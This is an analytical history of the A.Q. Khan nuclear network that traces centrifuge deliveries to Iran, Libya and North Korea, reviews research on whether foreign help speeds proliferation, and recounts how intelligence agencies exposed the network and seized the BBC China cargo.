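Albright and Hinderstein calculated that 500 P-1 centrifuges could produce in a year about a quarter of the highly enriched uranium needed for one weapon. That would not have given Iran a bomb programme, and the machines were probably more useful as models to copy and to practise on. Iranian officials met the suppliers 13 times between 1994 and 1999, and discussed technical problems among other subjects. The Iranians' questions support Iran's claim that it was still struggling in those years to make components and build reliable machines.

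Iran first put uranium gas into a centrifuge in 1999, twelve years after it received the drawings. By 2002 it had fed uranium into as many as 19 machines. Meanwhile, it set up workshops to make centrifuge parts, most of them owned by military industrial organisations, and bought special metals and vacuum equipment abroad. In 2001 it began building two plants at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant for more than 50,000. Libya had tried to buy an entire plant from the network, but Iran had to make nearly all its machines itself because the deliveries it received could fill only a hundredth of the main plant.

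The pilot plant received its first uranium on 25 June 2003. By October technicians were completing a cascade of 164 machines, which Iran shut down in November after agreeing to suspend enrichment. Iran resumed enrichment in early 2006. The following winter it was feeding gas into cascades at the pilot plant, and samples from the first 164-machine cascade showed uranium enriched to as much as 4.2 percent, according to the IAEA. On 3 November 2007 inspectors confirmed that Iran had installed 18 such cascades, or 2,952 centrifuges, at the main plant and had fed gas into all of them. The cascades were still processing less uranium than a plant of that design should.

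Iran reached a working cascade about 19 years after the 1987 drawings and 12 years after the 1994 shipment. That time includes a suspension of more than two years.

Iran's own dates should be treated with caution because it changed them repeatedly. In February 2003 it told inspectors that its centrifuge work had begun in 1997 and drew only on published information and computer simulations. IAEA experts looked at Natanz and concluded that this was impossible. In August Iran conceded that it had launched the programme in 1985 and received foreign drawings around 1987. In October it admitted to testing centrifuges with uranium, which it had previously denied. It first mentioned the P-2 drawings in January 2004, and said at first that they had arrived in 1994, then in about 1995, and finally in 1996.

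These corrections moved the start of the programme back by more than a decade and so made Iran's progress look slower. The remaining doubt concerns the P-2. Iran says that it left the drawings untouched until 2002 because it lacked the skills to use them, and then hired a private contractor, who reported making seven modified rotors. In 2004 the IAEA was not convinced that Iran had done no P-2 work between receiving the drawings and 2002, because the contractor had adapted the design so soon after first seeing it. By 2007 the agency had found no credible evidence that Iran had bought P-2 machines or components in that period, and it accepted Iran's account of the work it had declared. The contractor could get most materials inside Iran, but he tried to order tens of thousands of magnets abroad, and the suppliers cancelled the orders.

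Iran's weapon plans advanced separately. The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021), a commentary by two analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes a plan to build five bombs by 2003, which Iran eventually decided against. Iran has always denied seeking nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has built one.

### Iran's programme since the 2025 strikes

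Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement with six powers and began to exceed them in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew. In 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of this material on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency cannot establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

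On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran had declared a further plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. As of November 2026 the IAEA did not know the plant's exact location, its condition or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels that was among the targets.

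A second war began on 28 February 2026 and again brought strikes on nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The IAEA stopped all its inspection work inside Iran that month (IAEA, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this sort of response "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

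The bombing destroyed far more centrifuges than Khan sold to Iran. But Iran had been making its own machines for more than twenty years, so losing a plant did not return it to its position in 1987. Outsiders cannot currently check whether Iran still has the workshops, materials and engineers to rebuild quickly.

### North Korea

Khan helped North Korea with uranium enrichment, but its first bombs used plutonium from its own reactor at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. North Korea tested its first device in October 2006.

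North Korea has never given inspectors an account of what it received. In 2005 Albright and Hinderstein found strong evidence that it had at least centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of potential suppliers, though North Korea then denied having a centrifuge programme. Musharraf made the most specific public statement in his memoir *In the Line of Fire* (2006), where he wrote that Khan had sent nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, some related equipment and special oils, and had coached North Koreans in the technology, including on visits to Pakistan's centrifuge plants.

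Musharraf had access to Pakistan's investigation, but he had a reason to present the transfers as Khan's private business, since he denied any barter for missiles. If Pakistan bartered for missiles as state policy, North Korea may have received more help, over a longer period, than he admitted, so his figure is best read as a minimum.

If the account of the visits is true, North Korean engineers spent time with people who ran working centrifuges, which Libya said its own engineers never did. This would help explain how North Korea achieved so much with so few machines, though no outsider has been able to confirm what its engineers learned.

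Outsiders first saw the result in November 2010, when North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in the United States, to a new hall at Yongbyon. His report, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), describes a modern plant that his hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. They told him that construction had begun in April 2009 and that the plant had started operating a few days before his visit and was making fuel for a reactor. They also said North Korea had made all the components itself, modelled on centrifuges at a Japanese plant and at Almelo, the source of Khan's own designs.

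Hecker could see the machines but could not verify that they were enriching anything. He doubted that North Korea could have built such a plant in 18 months without earlier work somewhere else, so it is impossible to say how long after the deliveries the country built its first plant. It took about a decade or more if Yongbyon was the first, and less if there was an earlier hidden plant.

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, and the agency now follows the programme mainly through satellite images. It believes North Korea is running an enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, as well as the original one at Yongbyon. In August 2026 it described a second enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, and signs that an annex at Kangson had begun operating in January, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*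 (2026). The IAEA identified the new Yongbyon building by comparing satellite images with photographs that North Korea had chosen to publish of a June visit by its leader, Kim Jong Un.

The expansion has continued since then. Between mid-September and late October 2026, North Korea built the outside of an extension to the original Yongbyon plant, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). The plutonium reactor also still appears to be running. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, put the arsenal at "a few dozen warheads" in April, according to Daily Sabah's *North Korea expanding ability to build nuclear weapons*. He did not say how many were plutonium weapons and how many were uranium weapons, so the figure doesn't show how many warheads came from enrichment.

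North Korea would have had nuclear weapons without Khan. Enrichment gave it another source of bomb material, so it no longer depends on one small reactor. According to the Dispatch, enrichment also allowed it to develop more powerful weapons. It is unclear how much of the present programme derives from the network, because North Korea can now build thousands of centrifuges and has long since advanced beyond the few samples it received.

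### Deliveries and results compared

In these three cases, the size of the delivery was a poor predictor of the result. Libya and Iran are the closest comparison because they bought the same type of machine from the same suppliers, and Iran's main consignment was largely goods originally meant for Libya. Iran was testing a centrifuge with uranium within about five years of the first of those shipments. Libya received complete machines in 1997 but had no working cascade when it stopped its program in 2003. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because a small Iranian team had already done some years of research.

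The table counts enrichment as working once a cascade of centrifuges has enriched uranium. If a single centrifuge were enough, Iran's date would be 1999. Libya's entry would stay the same, because Libya, by its own account, never used uranium in a centrifuge.

| Customer | What the network delivered | First delivery to working enrichment | Outcome | Entries that rest on the customer's own statements |
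|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | L-1 documents and some parts (1991); 20 complete L-1s and parts for 200 more (1997); two L-2s (2000); many L-2 parts, but no rotating ones (from 2002); about 2 tonnes of uranium gas; weapon documents | Not reached in almost 13 years | No enriched uranium; programme abandoned in December 2003 | The 1991 delivery, in part; the test dates; the claim that it did no work on the weapon documents. Inspectors saw the machines and parts. |
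| Iran | P-1 drawings and sample parts (1987); parts for 500 P-1s (1994–96); P-2 drawings (1996) | About 19 years from the drawings, or 12 from the first large shipment | Large home-built programme; known plants destroyed or badly damaged in 2025; present state unverified | The small scale of work before 1993; the 1999 test; the absence of P-2 work before 2002. Network members supported the account of the deliveries, and inspectors saw the cascades. |
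| North Korea | Probably designs, supplier lists, coaching and about two dozen P-1s and P-2s (1990s to early 2000s) | Unknown; a plant existed by November 2010 | First bombs from plutonium; enrichment now expanding at Yongbyon and Kangson | The 2010 plant's capacity, start date and home-made parts. The delivery figures come from Musharraf, not from North Korea. |

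## Did outside help speed the spread of the bomb, and why was there no larger cascade?

Khan's three customers are too few to show how much foreign help usually matters to a nuclear programme. Researchers who have compared larger groups of states disagree with one another. Some find that help made a state far more likely to get the bomb. Others find that most states could manage without help, or that the states that most needed it were the least able to use it.

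### The statistical case that help matters

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, examined 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and asked whether those that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The term covers help designing or making a weapon, the supply of a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, and help building a plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. It excludes help with missiles, ordinary reactors and uranium mining. Twelve states received sensitive assistance in those years, beginning with China in 1958.

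The study used a Cox proportional-hazards model to compare each state that acquired nuclear weapons with the states that had not yet done so, and to estimate how much each factor multiplied the risk of acquiring them. Kroenig found that sensitive assistance raised this risk by 711 percent, to about eight times the level without it, after allowing for factors that included wealth, industrial capacity, lasting rivalries, alliances with a nuclear power, type of government and openness to trade. Among the 18 states that had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 percent.

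The second figure is more useful. Suppliers tend to help states that are already trying to get the bomb, so an estimate for all states may attribute to outside help what was really due to a state's determination. Looking only at states with programmes reduces that problem but does not remove it, because a supplier may prefer a serious programme to a half-hearted one. When Kroenig matched recipients with similar states that had received no help, the effect grew to roughly 1,200 percent. But he matched them on the same kinds of factors as before, none of which measures how badly a government wanted the bomb.

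The estimate also depends on very few cases. Nine states had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's result held when he removed any one of these three, but it was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two. The other nine of the twelve recipients had no bomb in 2000. One of them, North Korea, has since built nuclear weapons, though its first bombs used plutonium from its own reactor.

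In the same model, a state's own industry mattered more than foreign help. A state that made steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 30 times the risk of one below that threshold.

Kroenig's case histories show how outside help can succeed. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plant for separating plutonium, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Unlike Libya, both recipients got experienced people along with the equipment.

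Albright and Hinderstein similarly think Iran probably could not have developed centrifuge enrichment without Khan's network. Iran progressed slowly even with the drawings, which makes this plausible but doesn't show what Iranian engineers would have done without them.

Fitzpatrick goes further, arguing that every country with nuclear weapons relied on some key technology from elsewhere. This is compatible with Kroenig's count of three out of nine because Fitzpatrick includes black-market purchases and foreign experts, and notes that even the wartime American project used foreign experts. But if every successful state had help in this broad sense, that help cannot explain why those states succeeded and others did not.

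Khan's dealings with North Korea also had a political effect, regardless of how well his centrifuges worked. Fitzpatrick argues that these dealings brought down the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme. North Korea then resumed the programme and tested a plutonium bomb. If Fitzpatrick is right, Khan contributed to that test, which took place four years before any outsider saw a North Korean enrichment plant.

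### States that built centrifuges alone

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s design, without foreign help or controlled imports. Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, Kemp says the research included talks with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran.

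Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with few engineers and modest technology, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a report on the study. Kemp thinks many or most developing countries could now do the same. The manufacturing tools a centrifuge programme needs were state of the art in the 1950s, when the United States designed its controls, but have since become ordinary. Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, when Khan was building up his business.

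Khan's customers gained time, even if they may have been able to make what he sold them themselves. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a study done decades earlier by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission. The study found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly. That finding agrees with most of what Kemp says and most of what Albright and Hinderstein say, though Kemp disagrees with Albright and Hinderstein about whether Iran would have succeeded eventually.

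Kemp makes an exception for Libya and possibly Iraq. He thinks their own political and bureaucratic institutions held both back, because a state has to know how to run a research and development programme. The political scientists Jacques Hymans and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also attribute failed programmes to weak management and institutions. If they are right, sending such a state more equipment does little good, because the organisation receiving it is too weak to use it well. Kroenig's measure of industrial capacity may partly capture management ability too, because a government that can run steelworks and a large power grid has some practice in managing engineers.

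Export controls would then work best against the states least able to build a bomb anyway. Nextgov reports that Kemp still sees a use for controls against those states, and against higher-performance centrifuges and other routes to a weapon.

### Why drawings are not enough

Outside help often disappoints, and the usual explanation is tacit knowledge. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their 1995 study, compares this knowledge to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions.

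The main example is the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, and it ended up with a noticeably different design.

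The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of those four years went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by the war. Even perfect instructions would not have provided the factories. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in a CIA journal, gives two other examples that don't have this problem.

The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, was invented at Berkeley. Its builders published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not get one working until they hired somebody who had already built one. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed badly, partly because they were inexperienced and partly because they were trying new designs.

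Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that rarely stops a determined state. It causes more early failures, higher costs and longer delays. The delays give other governments time for diplomacy or economic pressure.

The tacit knowledge a task requires can also change over time. When biologists first developed the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, a laboratory often had one technician who could make it work. Later the laboratory could buy a machine that did the difficult part. Something similar may explain Kemp's findings, since modern machine tools do work that once needed an exceptional craftsman. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, expect AI systems to go further by replacing some of the expert guidance that nuclear programmes have had to get from people. If so, the slow progress of past programmes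 is a poor guide to how quickly future ones will progress.

Montgomery, who blamed the slow progress of Khan's customers on missing tacit knowledge, has also argued that outside help can slow a programme down. The Khan record offers plausible examples. Iran received poor components that the network had to replace, and Libya waited for rotors that never came. Dennis adds that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, had already bought advanced Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could use.

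### Where the researchers really disagree

Much of the dispute arises because the studies asked different questions. Kroenig asked whether a state ended up with a bomb, Kemp asked whether it could build a centrifuge, and Dennis focused mainly on how long the work takes. Together, their evidence suggests that a state with competent engineers could often succeed alone if it had enough time, and that help from experienced people could let it finish sooner. Badly run programmes got much less from the same help.

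Kroenig and Dennis disagree about how much China's help mattered to Pakistan. Kroenig cites the view that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its bomb without the Chinese design. Dennis thinks that the design and the highly enriched uranium that reportedly came with it hardly sped up the programme, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build a weapon. By Kroenig's dates, Pakistan assembled its first weapon in 1990, about eight years after the reported gift. That is slow for a state with a proven design and material for two bombs, which supports Dennis's view, but it does not show how long Pakistan would have taken without either.

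Kroenig and Kemp also draw opposite lessons for policy. Kroenig recommends that researchers focus less on which states want nuclear weapons and more on which can make them. Kemp wants governments to concentrate on motives because they can no longer control the technology. Kemp's argument is stronger for centrifuges. Most states that developed the technology on their own could have gone further but chose not to, which ability alone cannot explain. Kroenig's approach still applies to states like Libya, which had the desire and the money but lacked the ability.

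### Why forecasts of a cascade failed

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The fear was reasonable at the time. Many countries considered or began weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026).

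A cascade could have started either because new nuclear states supplied others or because their neighbours felt threatened and began programmes of their own. India's 1974 test did prompt Khan to offer Pakistan his services, but neither that test nor the later ones by India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea from 2006 set off a wider wave. Fitzpatrick thought a Libyan bomb would probably have led one or more of Libya's neighbours to seek their own, but Libya decided to disarm, so his forecast was never tested.

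Few states were willing to supply the technology. In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) lists only six suppliers in about four decades, and France alone supplied five of the twelve recipients. He found that the supplier's own strategic position mattered most. A state rarely helped a country if a bomb would take away its military advantage over that country. It was more willing to help if the two shared an enemy, or if the superpowers had little hold over the supplier. This reasoning fits governments better than it fits Khan, who was also selling for profit.

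Many states that could have built a bomb had American protection instead. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil 2026) describes a long-standing bargain in which the United States defends its partners and they give up nuclear ambitions. Dalton (2026) says alliances, international institutions and domestic laws have been remarkably effective, and names Italy and Sweden as partners that considered a bomb and dropped the idea. In Kroenig's main model, a defence pact with a nuclear power cut the risk by roughly 80 percent. That estimate is shaky because it only just meets the loosest usual test of statistical significance, and fails that test among states that already had programmes.

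This kind of protection lasts only as long as allies believe in it. Chevreuil notes that the bargain has been under re-examination since Donald Trump's first administration, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that losing it could be destabilising. The low number of nuclear states in the past is therefore weak evidence that the number will stay low over the next few decades.

The threat of sanctions also discouraged states from seeking the bomb. Even a friend of the United States would risk American sanctions by doing so, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). But other priorities can easily override sanctions, as they did in Pakistan's case. Mian recounts that the United States cut off aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment programme, then offered nine months later to waive the sanctions because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. It reimposed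 them after the Soviet withdrawal, by which time Pakistan had the bomb.

Civilian nuclear trade gave governments something to lose if they sought weapons. *Supply to Deny* argues that nuclear exports have strengthened efforts against proliferation, a benefit that research on the dangers of assistance tends to overlook. Kroenig found some support for this, as states that had received help with an ordinary reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. This may be because they had accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of peaceful technology in exchange for not building weapons.

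Many governments also did not want a bomb enough to build one. Kemp told MIT News that most states with the technology seem satisfied knowing they could build a weapon if they needed one. They value their economic and security ties, and many regard doing without nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible state. This is why estimates of capability are poor forecasts of behaviour. In 2007, American intelligence agencies thought Iran might be able to produce a weapon as early as 2009, but there is still no public evidence that it has built one.

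Nobody can say how much each of these restraints contributed. Sweden had capable engineers, close Western ties, much trade to lose and a public debate about the morality of the bomb, so its decision not to build one fits almost any explanation. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) identifies five serious problems in statistical studies of proliferation. For example, the dates when programmes began and ended are often unclear, and the usual variables leave out influences such as prestige and bureaucratic power. Kroenig tried alternative dates and got similar results, but better dates cannot make up for having only three assisted states that succeeded.

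The failed forecasts may have helped prevent the spread they predicted. Kennedy's warning came five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and governments that expected 25 nuclear states had a strong reason to negotiate it.

### Recipients that became suppliers

Two of the twelve recipients on Kroenig's list, China and Pakistan, later became suppliers. China, which the Soviet Union helped from 1958, went on to help Pakistan, Iran and Algeria. Technology from Pakistan later reached Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig treats Khan's sales as Pakistani state policy, which is doubtful for Libya. That makes six onward supply relationships, an average of one for every two recipients. At that rate, a chain tends to die out unless the original suppliers keep starting new ones.

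Ten of the twelve recipients supplied nobody, and the other two supplied three states each. Four of the twelve had no supplier except China or Pakistan. This pattern supports Montgomery's view that a few hubs supplied many customers, so missing one supplier can do far more damage than one would expect from the average.

The chain also moved slowly. China began supplying Pakistan in 1981, 23 years after it first received Soviet help. Khan's associates made their first major sale 12 years after he brought the designs home.

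Of Khan's customers, North Korea is the most likely to have gone on to help another country. Kroenig notes that it may have helped Syria build a nuclear reactor between 2001 and 2007. Israel bombed the site in September 2007. Even if North Korea helped as much as American officials believe, it would not have been passing on what Khan supplied, because it had learned to build reactors before it dealt with him. Kroenig also found no firm evidence that North Korea gave Syria a way to separate plutonium, which Syria would have needed to make bomb material from the reactor's fuel.

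The other suspected transfer is Libya's uranium gas, whose origin the IAEA could not confirm. If North Korea sent it, the transfer gave Libya material but not the means to enrich it. There is no confirmed case of Iran, Libya or North Korea passing Khan's centrifuge technology to another state. Libya never mastered the technology, but Iran and North Korea did, and they have had it for longer than Pakistan had before Khan began selling it. A lack of time or skill therefore does not explain their restraint.

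These counts include only transfers that somebody discovered. Kroenig assumed that secret nuclear assistance generally becomes known within a few years, but one transfer to Libya stayed hidden for 16 years. Khan's network delivered centrifuge documents and components there in 1991, and inspectors did not learn of the delivery until 2007. Kroenig's list dates the first help to Libya to 1997, but correcting the date barely affects his estimate, because Libya never built a bomb.

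## How was the network discovered, and what could no longer be recovered?

Khan's network made its first major sale in 1987, and nobody stopped the network until October 2003. Foreign governments had reasons to suspect him from about 1975 onward. They missed some sales altogether, and they saw signs of others but could not be sure what the signs meant. Better intelligence could have prevented both failures. In the last three years, however, they knew that Libya was buying centrifuges from him, and they chose to let the deliveries continue while they learned more.

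### Suspicion without proof, 1975 to 1999

The Dutch had the first chance to stop Khan. Ruud Lubbers, economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said that the CIA asked the Netherlands in 1975 and again in 1986 not to act against him, according to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). The Carnegie Endowment (2005) instead dates the two requests to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Khan kept visiting the Netherlands, at least once with the approval of the head of the Dutch security service, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. Veerman, the photographer who had reported Khan, lost his job. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded that the dismissal was probably connected with his reports.

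The journalists Douglas Frantz and Catherine Collins see 1975 as the great missed opportunity to stop Khan. In WVTF's *The 'Fallout' Of The CIA's Race To Get Khan* (2011), Frantz argues that arresting him then would have greatly delayed Pakistan's bomb and kept Iran from getting as far as it has. The first claim is plausible, but the second relies on hindsight, because in 1975 Khan was stealing for his own government and nobody had reason to expect him to export the technology. A request in 1986 not to arrest him would be harder to defend, since he was by then ordering far more parts than Pakistan needed. But the Dutch could have arrested him only if he visited, and he had won his appeal the year before.

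Western agencies did not suspect Pakistani help to Iran until the early 1990s, several years after the 1987 sale. They also missed the 1991 delivery to Libya. They still saw Khan only as a buyer for Pakistan, and his purchases looked similar whether the parts were for Kahuta or for a customer.

According to Albright and Hinderstein, governments did little once their agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran. Iran's main consignment arrived after that, in 1994 and 1996. Tahir later told Malaysian police that he had arranged the shipment of two containers of used centrifuge units from Pakistan through Dubai, and that the Iranians had paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. The offer to Iraq came to light in 1995, but Pakistan denied it and Western governments did not act.

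In the 1990s, British intelligence had only intermittent clues that Khan was discussing sales, and successive Pakistani governments denied everything and blocked investigations. Albright and Hinderstein nevertheless put part of the blame on Washington, which too often placed other priorities ahead of exposing him. A government that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Pakistan had little incentive to look for better proof.

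### Watching from the inside, 2000 to 2003

American and British intelligence penetrated the network around 2000. *Case Study*, a 2005 chapter on Libya by a US presidential commission on intelligence, reported that American agencies had learned by 2000 of centrifuge shipments bound for Libya. They later discovered that the network had also supplied a weapon design. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, worked out the scale of the network's business in stages. The table compares its conclusions with the deliveries the IAEA later established.

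| When | What British intelligence had concluded | What reached Libya |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Somebody was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya, and there was evidence of a link to Khan (April). The network was expanding to mass-produce components (September). | Two L-2 centrifuges and two small cylinders of uranium gas (September) |
| 2001 to March 2002 | Khan had moved his base out of Pakistan, ran the business through associates in Dubai and had production facilities in Malaysia. | A large cylinder of uranium gas (February 2001); a precision machine workshop (late 2001); weapon documents (late 2001 or early 2002) |
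| July 2002 to January 2003 | The network was central to every part of Libya's weapons programme, and Libya's possible progress was becoming a serious concern. | L-2 components in large quantities (from December 2002) |

The identity of the first informants is not public. The best-known informants are the Tinners, a family of Swiss engineers who made centrifuge equipment for the network. According to press reports, one of the sons, Urs, worked for the CIA from about 2000. According to Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, his father, Friedrich, told a Swiss court in 2012 that he had made the first contact himself, and the family's $1 million contract with a CIA front company dates from June 2003. If the father's account is right, the breakthrough of 2000 came from someone else.

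Officials put off closing the network because they wanted to find the rest of it and to learn more about the other nuclear programmes it was supplying. George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, argued in a memoir quoted in Tobey (2017), *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, that an agency which acts on its first piece of evidence may remove only the visible part of a network and leave the rest able to rebuild. In the meantime, the CIA tried to watch Khan so closely that he could do little harm.

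Later events give this argument some support. When news of the *BBC China* seizure got out, some members of the network apparently realised they had been discovered, and destroyed evidence. If the agencies had moved in 2000, when they knew fewer names, they might have lost more evidence.

Frantz and Collins think the CIA was addicted to information and reluctant to act, according to a summary of their book by the American radio programme Fresh Air. They also suggest a bureaucratic motive, according to a review published by the Arms Control Association, because the CIA stayed in charge of the policy as long as the aim was to spy on Khan. That motive is hard to prove, but waiting clearly did harm. Tenet himself acknowledged that the CIA had confirmed Khan was delivering centrifuges to customers.

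The weapon documents are the strongest evidence against the claim that close surveillance made Khan fairly harmless. In July 2002 the British government feared that he might go on to help his customers build warheads, but Libya had already received the documents months earlier. A raid in 2000 or 2001 might not have prevented the delivery, but the agencies were evidently not following the network closely enough to step in before its most dangerous deliveries.

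Tenet's defence also does not apply to the 1990s, when Iran received its large shipments. The agencies had not yet penetrated the network, so they were not letting those deliveries through to learn more about it. The earlier delay probably did more damage than the later one, because Iran learned to enrich uranium and Libya never did.

### The *BBC China* and Libya's renunciation

Libya began talking about its weapons before anyone seized its centrifuge parts. In March 2003, as the Iraq war began, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the Libyan intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air". American and British intelligence officers met the Libyans in April, May and August, and met Gaddafi himself in September. The Americans insisted on verifying any disarmament themselves, but Libya would not agree. Libya still had centrifuge parts on order during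 these talks.

That autumn the CIA learned that the *BBC China*, a German-flagged ship, was carrying some of those parts from Dubai to Libya. Stopping the ship would alert Khan, so the Americans approached President Musharraf first. On 25 September, in a New York hotel suite, Tenet told him that Khan was betraying Pakistan and showed him blueprints that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. Tobey explains that Tenet emphasized betrayal because Khan was a national hero, and Pakistanis would care more that he had sold their country's secrets than that he had spread nuclear technology.

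The ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, in southern Italy, on 3 October by Tobey's account and 4 October by RUSI's. According to one account, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload, and US military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. The shipping papers listed used machine parts, but the containers held thousands of centrifuge components from the Malaysian factory. Nobody had stopped the factory's three earlier shipments. The searchers also missed centrifuge parts from Turkey that were on the same ship, and these went on to Libya. The agencies still had gaps in their knowledge after three years inside the network, so they could have waited indefinitely for a complete picture.

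On 7 October a British officer confronted the Libyans with the seizure. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. Twelve days later, after resisting verification for half a year, they let in a team of American and British experts. The team left convinced that Libya was still hiding things, particularly about its nuclear work. In late November the negotiators presented more evidence, and during a second visit in December the Libyans admitted that they had a nuclear weapons programme and weapon design documents from Khan. Libya publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes on 19 December, after Tony Blair, the British prime minister, telephoned Gaddafi to press for a clear statement.

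The US commission judged the seizure a critical factor in this decision. It also thought Libya's slow progress towards a bomb may have helped persuade Gaddafi. He had been seeking better relations with the West, and Western investment, since the late 1990s. The order of events suggests Libya already wanted a deal and had hoped to get one without full disclosure. After the seizure, it could no longer assume that the Americans and British were only guessing about what it was hiding.

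Some American officials later credited the interception of the *BBC China* to the Proliferation Security Initiative, President George W. Bush's arrangement for states to cooperate in stopping weapons shipments. But Tenet wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with it. Tobey thinks the allies would have stopped the ship without the initiative, but that Germany's and Italy's membership made the job easier.

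Pakistan moved more slowly than Libya. Musharraf had promised Tenet to take care of the matter, and Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, brought Musharraf stronger evidence on 6 October. Khan remained free into the new year. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, recalled calling Musharraf in early 2004 to warn that Washington would make the story public within weeks. Pakistan then took Khan into custody, and he confessed on television on 4 February.

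### What safeguards contributed

Informants inside the network did most to expose Libya's programme, followed by the seized cargo and Libya's own admissions. According to *Case Study*, technical intelligence collection, such as satellite imagery, added little on the nuclear side.

Safeguards did not reveal the Libyan programme, although Libya had been under a safeguards agreement since 1980. Its declared nuclear installations were a Soviet-built research reactor and a small test assembly at Tajura. Between 1984 and 1990, Libyan scientists irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in that reactor and processed some of them in the laboratory next door, separating a small amount of plutonium. Libya did not tell the IAEA about this work until it gave up its weapons programme. It had also concealed its imports of uranium gas. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that traditional inspections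 were weak at finding undeclared sites and materials. They recommend the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Libya accepted the protocol only after renouncing its programme.

Inspectors achieved more in Iran. When they first saw its centrifuges in February 2003, they recognised a modified Dutch design. That September the IAEA's board asked all countries to help resolve questions about Iran's purchases, which Albright and Hinderstein read as a diplomatic reference to Pakistan. Pressure on Pakistan was therefore growing before the *BBC China* sailed. But the inspectors' discovery came late, since Iran had received its first drawings sixteen years earlier and was already building its plants at Natanz.

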